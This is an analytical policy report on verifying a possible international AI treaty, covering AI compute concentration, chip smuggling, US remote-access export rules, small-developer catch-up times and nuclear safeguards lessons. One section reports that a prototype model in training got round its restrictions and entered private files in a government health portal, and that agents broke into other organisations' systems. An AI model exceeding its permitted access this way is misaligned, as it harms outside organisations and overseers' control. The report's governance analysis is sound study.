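On 30 November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. With cooling and other equipment, they could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owned the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was second, with about a million.

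A simple measure of concentration is the share of the world's AI compute at the ten largest sites. Epoch AI's June table allows a calculation for 31 March 2026:

| Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 690,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 490,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and DayOne Nusajaya (Malaysia) | 280,000 each |
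| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 250,000 |
| Amazon Madison, Google New Albany and Microsoft Goodyear | 210,000 each |
| Total | 3,270,000 |

The world total at that date was 20.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The ten sites therefore held about 16% of all AI compute, and the largest held 3.4%.

The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the world total is an estimate of chips sold, some of which were still in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI may also have missed a site that belonged in the top ten, since the sites it was tracking in March held only 26% of the total. But the November data give a similar result. The five largest sites had 28% of the IT power that Epoch AI was tracking, and it estimated that its sites covered about 45% of the world's AI compute. If compute is roughly proportional to power, the five held about 13% of the world total.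 The 90% confidence interval for the coverage estimate is 30% to 78%, so the five could have held anywhere from 8% to 22%.

### Concentration by company

Figures for individual companies come from sales records instead of satellite images. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide them among buyers. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

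Even honest reports from all five would leave a regulator unsure who is training what, because the companies that own the chips are not always the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. The owners also use chips for work unrelated to frontier models, such as choosing which advertisements to show. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading frontier developers.

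Epoch AI's sales-based totals for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips, and an overseer would most want to know about buyers who hide their purchases.

### Concentration by country

Pilz and colleagues' estimates of 75% for the United States and 15% for China remain the most carefully checked country shares, though they date from March 2025. Epoch AI's figures for chip owners do not show where the chips are, and its site data under-represent China, so comparing individual sites is safer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, puts Europe's share of world AI compute at 5%.

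Training compute is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated compute used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database, and in the latest data nearly all of it belongs to American and Chinese developers. The dashboard assigns each model to its developer's country, which may not be where the model was trained.

| Measure | Date | Share | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
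| Ten largest known sites | March 2026 | 16% | 84% |
| Five largest corporate owners | End of 2025 | 71% | 29% |
| United States and China as hosts | March 2025 | about 90% | about 10% |

The rows have different dates and datasets, but those differences can't explain so wide a gap between the row for sites and the other two. An agreement between the United States and China could in principle cover nearly all current AI compute, but inspecting only the ten largest sites would miss most of it.

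### The chip supply chain

Chip production has fewer participants than computing power does by any of these measures. ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The Economist counts South Korea's memory technology as a choke point alongside ASML and Taiwanese chipmaking.

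Chip design is less concentrated than it was. In Pilz and colleagues' data, a single Nvidia chip, the V100, supplied more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, although they had little information on Google's chips. Epoch AI's sales data now cover five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026)). Chips of Google's own design provide about three quarters of its compute, or roughly 19% of all the compute sold since 2022.

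A handful of companies sell nearly all AI chips, which helps an overseer estimate how much AI compute exists. This is largely why Epoch AI can estimate the world total. But an overseer cannot use that total to find the 15 million H100-equivalents that were outside the tracked sites in March.

### Signs that concentration may weaken

New projects are spreading to more countries. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), North America's share of the power in proposals for data centres above 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. The largest proposed data centres would generate all their own electricity off the grid, so an overseer could not get information about them from a grid operator.

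Many proposed data centres are never built. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by a venture investor, lists plans for up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 Blackwell chips in South Korea. But just under 5% of the chips it tracks from Nvidia's recent Grace-Blackwell generation were in operation, and roughly 80% had only been announced. Slow grid connections are one obstacle. According to The Economist, the average wait for a connection is three years in Britain and India and three and a half in Germany and South Korea, compared with two in the United States.

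Epoch AI is stricter and lists a planned site only if construction has started, but its June table still showed OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates reaching 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028 and a site at Sines in Portugal reaching 470,000 in late 2027. Nusajaya in Malaysia was the fifth-largest known site by power for part of November 2026. The American sites are growing as well, and the five largest planned sites are all in the United States (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)). Large sites are therefore growing while more countries acquire them, so a treaty would need more signatories even if the number of frontier-scale sites stayed small.

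Power shortages could also push developers to split training between sites. If the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies can supply that much power in one place and expect them to train across several locations more often. An inspector would then see several medium-sized sites, none of them large enough for the run on its own.

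Companies can also spread inference over many buildings. The same is true of much of reinforcement learning, a growing part of training in which the developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. Copies of the model in separate data centres can make the attempts and send back the results, so this part of training depends less on a single huge cluster. This also makes it harder to decide which buildings count as a "training site". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a new effort to estimate how much compute five leading developers devote to research, training and inference. An overseer would want the same breakdown for each building.

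### From few sites to easy oversight

A2 is about the chips needed to train frontier models, so it can be true even though 84% of AI computing power is outside the ten largest sites. Much of that 84% serves customers or runs advertising systems. The relevant measure for oversight is the number of sites that could carry out a forbidden training run.

The number of sites large enough for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example, which took 29 days on 100,000 H100s, is growing quickly. Excluding Zhangbei because of its later revision, Epoch AI's June table shows 14 sites with at least that capacity on 31 March 2026 and 24 on 11 June. At the November ratio for the five largest sites, about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the run needs about 91 MW of IT power. Epoch AI says that its coverage is weakest for data centres below 100 MW, so it could now miss one large enough for this run. Efficiency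 gains will reduce the power needed further. Between 2019 and 2025, the power needed for a given computing speed fell by about 25% a year.

A limit that rises with the frontier would be easier to enforce. Even then, sites much smaller than the largest could break it, because the largest company supercomputers have consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Many sites have a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

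The number of missing sites may still be manageable. If 15.7 GW represents 45% of the world's AI compute, the rest needs about 19 GW. If the missing sites were all just under 100 MW, there would be about 190, or between 45 and 370 given the uncertainty about coverage. Smaller sites would raise the number but be less useful for large runs. Several hundred buildings is a lot for a small research organisation to find with satellite images, but an inspectorate could plausibly handle that many if its members had agreed to declare their sites.

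These datasets are weak evidence about undeclared sites, because most of the sites in them belong to companies that got permits, announced their plans or attracted the press. Epoch AI successfully measured Abilene, using six separate sources on its power capacity, which shows how well outsiders can measure a data centre when its owner is not hiding it. Even at known sites, the analysts often cannot tell who is using the chips. For example, the June table lists no user for Nusajaya, one of the ten largest sites in the world.

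## Cases of AI developers acting outside the rules

The developers known to have acted outside the rules are mostly identifiable companies with customers. Smugglers have sent chips to China in breach of American export controls. Chinese companies have rented similar chips abroad, under rules whose meaning is still in dispute. AI agents built by leading American laboratories have broken into other organisations' computers, in an industry with few binding rules on training and testing. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a hidden group training a frontier model.

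### Smuggled chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023 it has also required one to send them to companies operating elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

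Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The US Justice Department said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That would buy roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 H100s. The number that arrived was probably lower, because the total includes failed attempts and H200s cost more. Even 5,000 chips would be only a twentieth of the cluster in the 10^26 FLOP example and would need about 19 months for the same run. The guilty plea is not evidence of what anyone computed with the chips.

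In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export some advanced chips to China case by case, so two identical chips in the same Chinese city can have different legal status. BIS asks applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, and an outside laboratory has to test each shipment before it leaves the United States.

An international overseer with a registry that followed each chip from the factory might have noticed that several thousand were missing, and location checks might have helped to find them. But the smuggling broke American rules about who may have chips, and China never agreed to those rules. A Chinese company that owns smuggled chips is not breaking any international rule on AI safety.

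Export controls may make an international inventory harder to compile. A company that declared smuggled chips to an overseer would be giving American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. A treaty that required full declarations would probably need an amnesty for chips already in place, which the United States might well refuse.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could use advanced AI chips without smuggling them. As the United States tightened its export controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies built data centres in the region to supply computing power to customers in China, though some of the chips probably went on to China.

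It is disputed whether the renting was lawful. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the supplier does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. In October 2023 it issued a rule requiring a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether a remote user counted.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. GAO, Congress's auditor, records that the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to apply the rule. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still held for Chinese companies outside China. It added that the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations to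 stop using their chips.

In November 2026 BIS took a stricter position. It now maintains that "for an entity" has always included cases in which a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. Supplying this computing power needed no licence under the earlier advice, but on the new reading some suppliers may have been breaking the law since 2023. National Law Review describes the new position as retroactive. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS advice that companies that broke the requirement should report themselves.

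"Rogue developers" seems too strong a term for these renters. Many of them apparently relied on what the regulator had published, and a company that rented a small share of a site seems to have been within the law on either reading. An overseer could have learned who was using the chips by requiring data centres to hand over their contracts and bills for each customer. Those records would have filled gaps such as the missing user in Epoch AI's data for Nusajaya.

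### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to stop companies getting round existing restrictions by renting data-centre capacity in third countries (BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*). The rule took effect three days later and also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule.

Under the new rule, anyone who exports advanced chips to a foreign data centre must find out whom it serves. The exporter needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the data centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

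The duty continues after delivery, so an operator that later starts serving such customers must get a licence itself, even if someone else imported the chips. Operators that were already serving them above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS will decide applications case by case, so operators can still rent above the threshold with permission.

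The threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance" (TPP), which BIS calculates from a chip's maximum speed and the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Passing the threshold takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had a higher limit and let a customer buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

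At the power figure used earlier, 758 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI's coverage starts to weaken. Satellite images are unlikely to reveal a cluster that small, but it will appear in the data centre's customer records. The rule therefore relies on records that the published measurements of data centres mostly lack.

At 40% of their maximum speed, 758 chips perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is still enough for a substantial training run. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in 38 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take just over a year, and 10^26 would take more than ten years. A Chinese company could therefore rent slightly less than the licensing threshold and train models that a strict safety treaty would forbid, though not frontier models.

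A company that splits its work between buildings may still fall under the rule, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system, even if they are only connected digitally. Biden's reporting requirement for clusters had no such provision. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them for separate jobs, such as inference for different customers.

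The rule has larger gaps elsewhere. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. It does not restrict what a company from France or India rents, however dangerous the company's project, unless that company is working for one from a listed country. That last condition is hard to apply, because an exporter may have to find out whether a data centre's permitted customer is training models for someone else.

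BIS also responded to smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the parties, products, quantities and destinations. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help an overseer estimate a site's capacity but would not identify its users.

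Courts may yet narrow the American rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale's lawyers think it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. They note that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the bill passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and then stalled in the Senate. BIS went ahead without it.

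The rule is a useful precedent for international oversight in one respect. A government that controls the supply of chips can try to make data centres worldwide identify their customers without signing a treaty or sending inspectors. But the information goes to the US government, and the rule mainly checks the customer's nationality. An international overseer would need to know what the customer is training, and it would have to ask American companies too.

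### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI agents hacked outside organisations. Some of these incidents happened during tests, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The 2026 incidents had nothing to do with smuggled or rented chips.

In June 2026, during training, a prototype OpenAI model tried to access an Australian government portal for health statistics, got round its restrictions and entered a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general email inbox that officials check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

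Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach. But he thought a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*).

The delay is arguably more worrying than the breach. Between June and September, OpenAI did not warn Australian officials that one of its models had been inside a government system. Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed. If so, a reporting deadline would have shortened only the rest of the delay. Either way, the government depended on OpenAI to find the intrusion, recognise its importance and send a warning to the right address.

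Better rules could have fixed part of this. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised mandatory reporting of AI security breaches only on 10 November, along with independent evaluation of frontier models and a new regulator. California already required large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only to the state. An international body could give every government a staffed contact point and require developers to notify the affected country. The planned US–China incident channel would do some of this for those two countries, but would not cover Australia.

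The pre-release testing demanded in the Finnish and Norwegian call would have come too late in the Australian case because the model was still in training. Evaluators would have needed access during development, or authority over how securely the developer isolated its training systems.

The US government can block foreign evaluators from testing American AI models even if the developer is willing to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is examining the latest ones, including Google's Gemini. It can do so because the White House reversed a ban on British access to new American models after lobbying by Narayan.

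The laboratories at least claim to want rules. OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules and how to hold companies to account, and Anthropic told it that governments "must set the rules". Such statements are easy to make, and a company may prefer rules that it helped to write. Still, overseeing a developer that identifies itself, admits an incident and asks for regulation is very different from overseeing a group that hides its training runs. The agent incidents are good evidence for stronger duties on known companies.

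### The missing case of a hidden developer

No hidden frontier project is known, which is some evidence that none existed. That evidence is stronger for large projects than for small ones. The month-long run in the earlier example would need as much power as a small city and staff who kept quiet, and suppliers, grid operators or former employees would have many chances to expose it. A group with 1,000 chips could escape public notice much more easily, as the 1-megawatt example illustrates.

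Secret AI projects are harder to detect when a state runs them. A government can classify a building, supply its electricity and punish people who talk about it. Intelligence agencies may also know of projects they have not disclosed. Public counts of data centres would not rule out such projects, because they probably miss more than half of the world's AI compute.

The documented cases are a biased sample. Smuggling cases become public when prosecutors catch someone, and incidents involving AI agents become public when a developer or victim discloses them. American cases are easier to find because American courts publish records and a large press covers American companies. An overseer therefore cannot work out from a count of known cases how many developers are breaking rules, or how many are doing so in China.

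### How soon a smaller developer could catch up

If the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability, a rogue developer can be dangerous even when it is years behind the frontier. One can estimate the delay before it reaches that level either from how far other developers trail the leaders or from how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Scher and colleagues give a similar figure, six months, for the nearest Chinese company. Both lags are short, but large companies with thousands of chips train the leading open-weight models. The three-month lag therefore measures how soon outsiders can download a model near the old frontier, not how soon a small group could train one.

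To keep a dangerous model from people who would download it, an overseer would have to intervene with the known company that trained it before the company published it.

For a group that does its own training, efficiency gains matter more. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time for a tenfold fall is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln g

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls tenfold in 2.1 years. At a factor of 6 each year, that takes 1.3 years. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take 10^25, and 758 H100s could train it in just over a year instead of more than ten.

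A small developer can therefore finish sooner by delaying its run until training is more efficient. It finishes soonest if it waits until the run would take 1 ÷ ln g years, which is about 11 months at 3× and just under 7 months at 6×. A developer whose run would already take less time than that finishes soonest by starting immediately. The table gives the time from today until each cluster finishes a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP model, again at 40% of maximum speed.

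| H100s | Start today | Best start at 3× a year | Best start at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (Scher and colleagues' limit) | 495 years | 6.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 758 (November 2026 rule) | 10.5 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 5,000 (roughly the Hsu case) | 1.6 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 days | 29 days |

Differences in cluster size matter much less if developers can wait. A developer with 16 chips has about a fiftieth of the hardware of one with 758, but at 3× a year it finishes only three and a half years later. At these rates, limits on hardware delay developers by years rather than decades.

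These times are optimistic in some ways, because a small developer has to learn about each improvement and laboratories keep some of their methods secret. It also needs data and skilled staff, and improvements that help large runs may do less for small ones. The times are pessimistic in other ways. The table is calculated for a developer that keeps the same chips throughout, but a developer could buy faster ones later, or start from an open-weight model and need much less training of its own.

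A fixed threshold weakens as fast as training efficiency improves. A limit of 758 H100s would have to fall to about 84 in two years to restrict training as tightly as it does now if efficiency improves 3× a year, or to about 21 if it improves 6×. A regulator would then have to ask about far more customers, including some small companies and university departments.

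## What nuclear safeguards and arms control achieved

Premise A3 is that outsiders can find and inspect large AI sites. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for more than sixty years, with mixed results. No state is publicly known to have taken enough material for a bomb from a plant that inspectors were monitoring. But several states built secret plants that the inspectors missed, and two that they caught, North Korea and Iran, later shut them out.

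### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for international control of nuclear technology went much further than inspection. In March 1946 a US State Department committee issued the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, its chairman, and David Lilienthal, who led its expert advisers. The advisers thought inspectors could not police national nuclear industries, because power stations and bombs need many of the same plants and materials. They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who operated such a plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

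In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the UN with a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy. He added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and said the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it would not give up its veto. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan that December, and the plan never took effect.

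*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic work, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will not accept an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A worldwide freeze on new data centres would do this, leaving the United States with about three quarters of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues counted. The Soviet Union probably also opposed the plan because it would have had to stop developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

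### How IAEA safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 relies on the kind of inspection that the 1946 advisers considered inadequate. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The other members promised never to make any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the procedure:

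1. Declaration. The state tells the IAEA where its nuclear material is and provides the layout of each facility. The basic agreement exempts uranium mines and mills.
2. Material accountancy. Each operator records how much material enters, leaves and stays in each part of the plant, and the state passes the accounts to the IAEA.
3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors close containers of stored material with seals that show tampering, and install cameras. If nobody has opened a container since the last visit, they do not have to measure its contents again.
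4. Inspection. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also compare the building with its declared layout. Some visits are at random times.
5. Follow-up. If the figures do not match, the IAEA asks the state to explain, repeats the count or requests a special inspection.
6. Reporting. The IAEA's Director General informs its Board of Governors, a group of member states, and the Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Board does not need proof that a state diverted material. It is enough that the IAEA cannot verify that none has gone missing.

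The NPT sets no penalties, so the Security Council and individual governments decide what happens next.

The first step is useful even when a state lies, because inspectors can check the details of the lie. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor.

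### Significant quantities and inspection frequency

The IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it should detect the loss. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This differs from a critical mass because it allows for material lost during manufacture, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235.

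| Material | Significant quantity | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three if it is still in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

The detection goal depends on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Converting highly enriched uranium would then take only weeks, so inspectors aim to check it every month. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment first, so inspectors have more time.

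Inspectors can save work by checking a random sample. If a state has tampered with M of N containers, the number they must check for a probability p of finding at least one is roughly:

checks = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

The IAEA aims for a 90–95% probability of detecting tampering with the most sensitive material. If a state has tampered with 100 of 1,000 containers, inspectors need to check about 22 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has tampered with only 10, they need to check about 230. A state that takes material from few containers has to take a lot from each, so inspectors also make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch large removals.

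According to Baker, critics consider the significant quantities too high because a bomb could need between an eighth and half as much material. They also say enrichment is much faster now than when the IAEA set its goals.

The system is fairly cheap for what it covers. In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Baker puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, roughly 2% of the estimated hardware cost of xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

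### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Part of the secret programme was in buildings next to those sites. Inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

The IAEA's agreement with Iraq was designed to check declared material, and inspectors had little authority to search for anything else. Baker lists experts' explanations for this gap, but notes that the experts give little evidence for them. Negotiators around 1970 apparently thought that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that few countries could build a complete nuclear fuel cycle on their own. They also thought that governments would not let inspectors move freely, and that there were no good methods for finding hidden plants.

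Iraq disproved the assumption about intelligence agencies, and the assumption about fuel cycles became less true as the technology spread. An AI treaty that exempted small clusters would rest on an assumption that could become outdated in the same way.

The IAEA first used powers it already had but had neglected, such as testing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it adopted the model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. States that do so must declare their uranium mines, nuclear research, the other buildings at nuclear sites, and factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for particles. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but a state that cannot give access may offer an alternative.

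Each state had to accept the protocol separately, and many did not. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, 137 also had the protocol. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA could conclude for 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. More than 25 years after the protocol was introduced, the IAEA could therefore give its full assurance for about 41% of the states with comprehensive agreements.

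Baker finds no known major failure of the combined system, but it has rarely been tested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol. The system also depends on tips from intelligence agencies. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared facilities. Such tips were the main reason the agency investigated in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while in Iraq it had special powers after the war.

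An AI inspectorate would probably need such tips too, which would give the countries with the best satellites and spies a lot of influence over whom it investigated.

### North Korea and the Khan network

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The United States gave the IAEA intelligence about suspicious sites, but North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

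Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test, but the response failed. Years of diplomacy delayed the programme, but other governments never persuaded or forced North Korea to give it up. An AI overseer could likewise detect a violation and be unable to stop it if the government responsible thinks its project is worth the sanctions.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, evaded controls by using private suppliers in several countries. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya. Western intelligence agencies tracked the trade, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

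Libya was under a comprehensive safeguards agreement when it bought machine parts in secret, but accounts of nuclear material could not reveal that trade. Baker includes Libya among the states whose secret facilities the IAEA missed. The case is the closest nuclear parallel to chip smuggling, since private middlemen broke national export laws and the buyer's declared inventory did not show the purchases.

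### Iran up to November 2026

Iran built secret enrichment facilities while under a comprehensive agreement, and the IAEA learned of them mainly from intelligence tips. A 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, brought unusually close monitoring, including of centrifuge production, and required UN approval for many nuclear-related purchases. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran expanded its programme. The Additional Protocol still let inspectors sample three suspected sites, where they found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Iran later stopped applying the protocol.

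On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. In September Iran agreed to procedures for the inspectors' return, and by November they had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand a full account of Iran's uranium (Radio Farda, 2025). Iran cancelled the September agreement that day, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

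A second war began in February 2026. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says inspectors may not enter the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and Iran's conditions are met.

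The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60%, on 13 June 2025. In significant quantities:

440.9 kg × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the detection goal for one significant quantity of this material is one month (IAEA, 2025). According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the agency's Director General said that by November 2026 it had lacked continuous knowledge of the stock for about 18 months.

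Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this does not prove that Iran diverted anything. It also describes another gap in the IAEA's knowledge. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

The attacks on Iran hit declared plants that the IAEA had inspected for years. A government asked to declare its data centres may therefore wonder whether the list will protect it from attack or help an enemy choose targets. Some countries may want guarantees against attack before they join, and an inspectorate cannot provide them.

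### Three inspections or seven

Arms control between nuclear powers had different aims from safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons and wanted to verify compliance with limits on testing or on the number of weapons.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, the Americans asked for seven, and the two sides also disagreed about procedures. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and that neither came from seismology.

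American opponents of a full ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Whether it could do so unnoticed depended on the geology, the cost of digging and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the work was. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, because someone can always describe another way to hide a training run.

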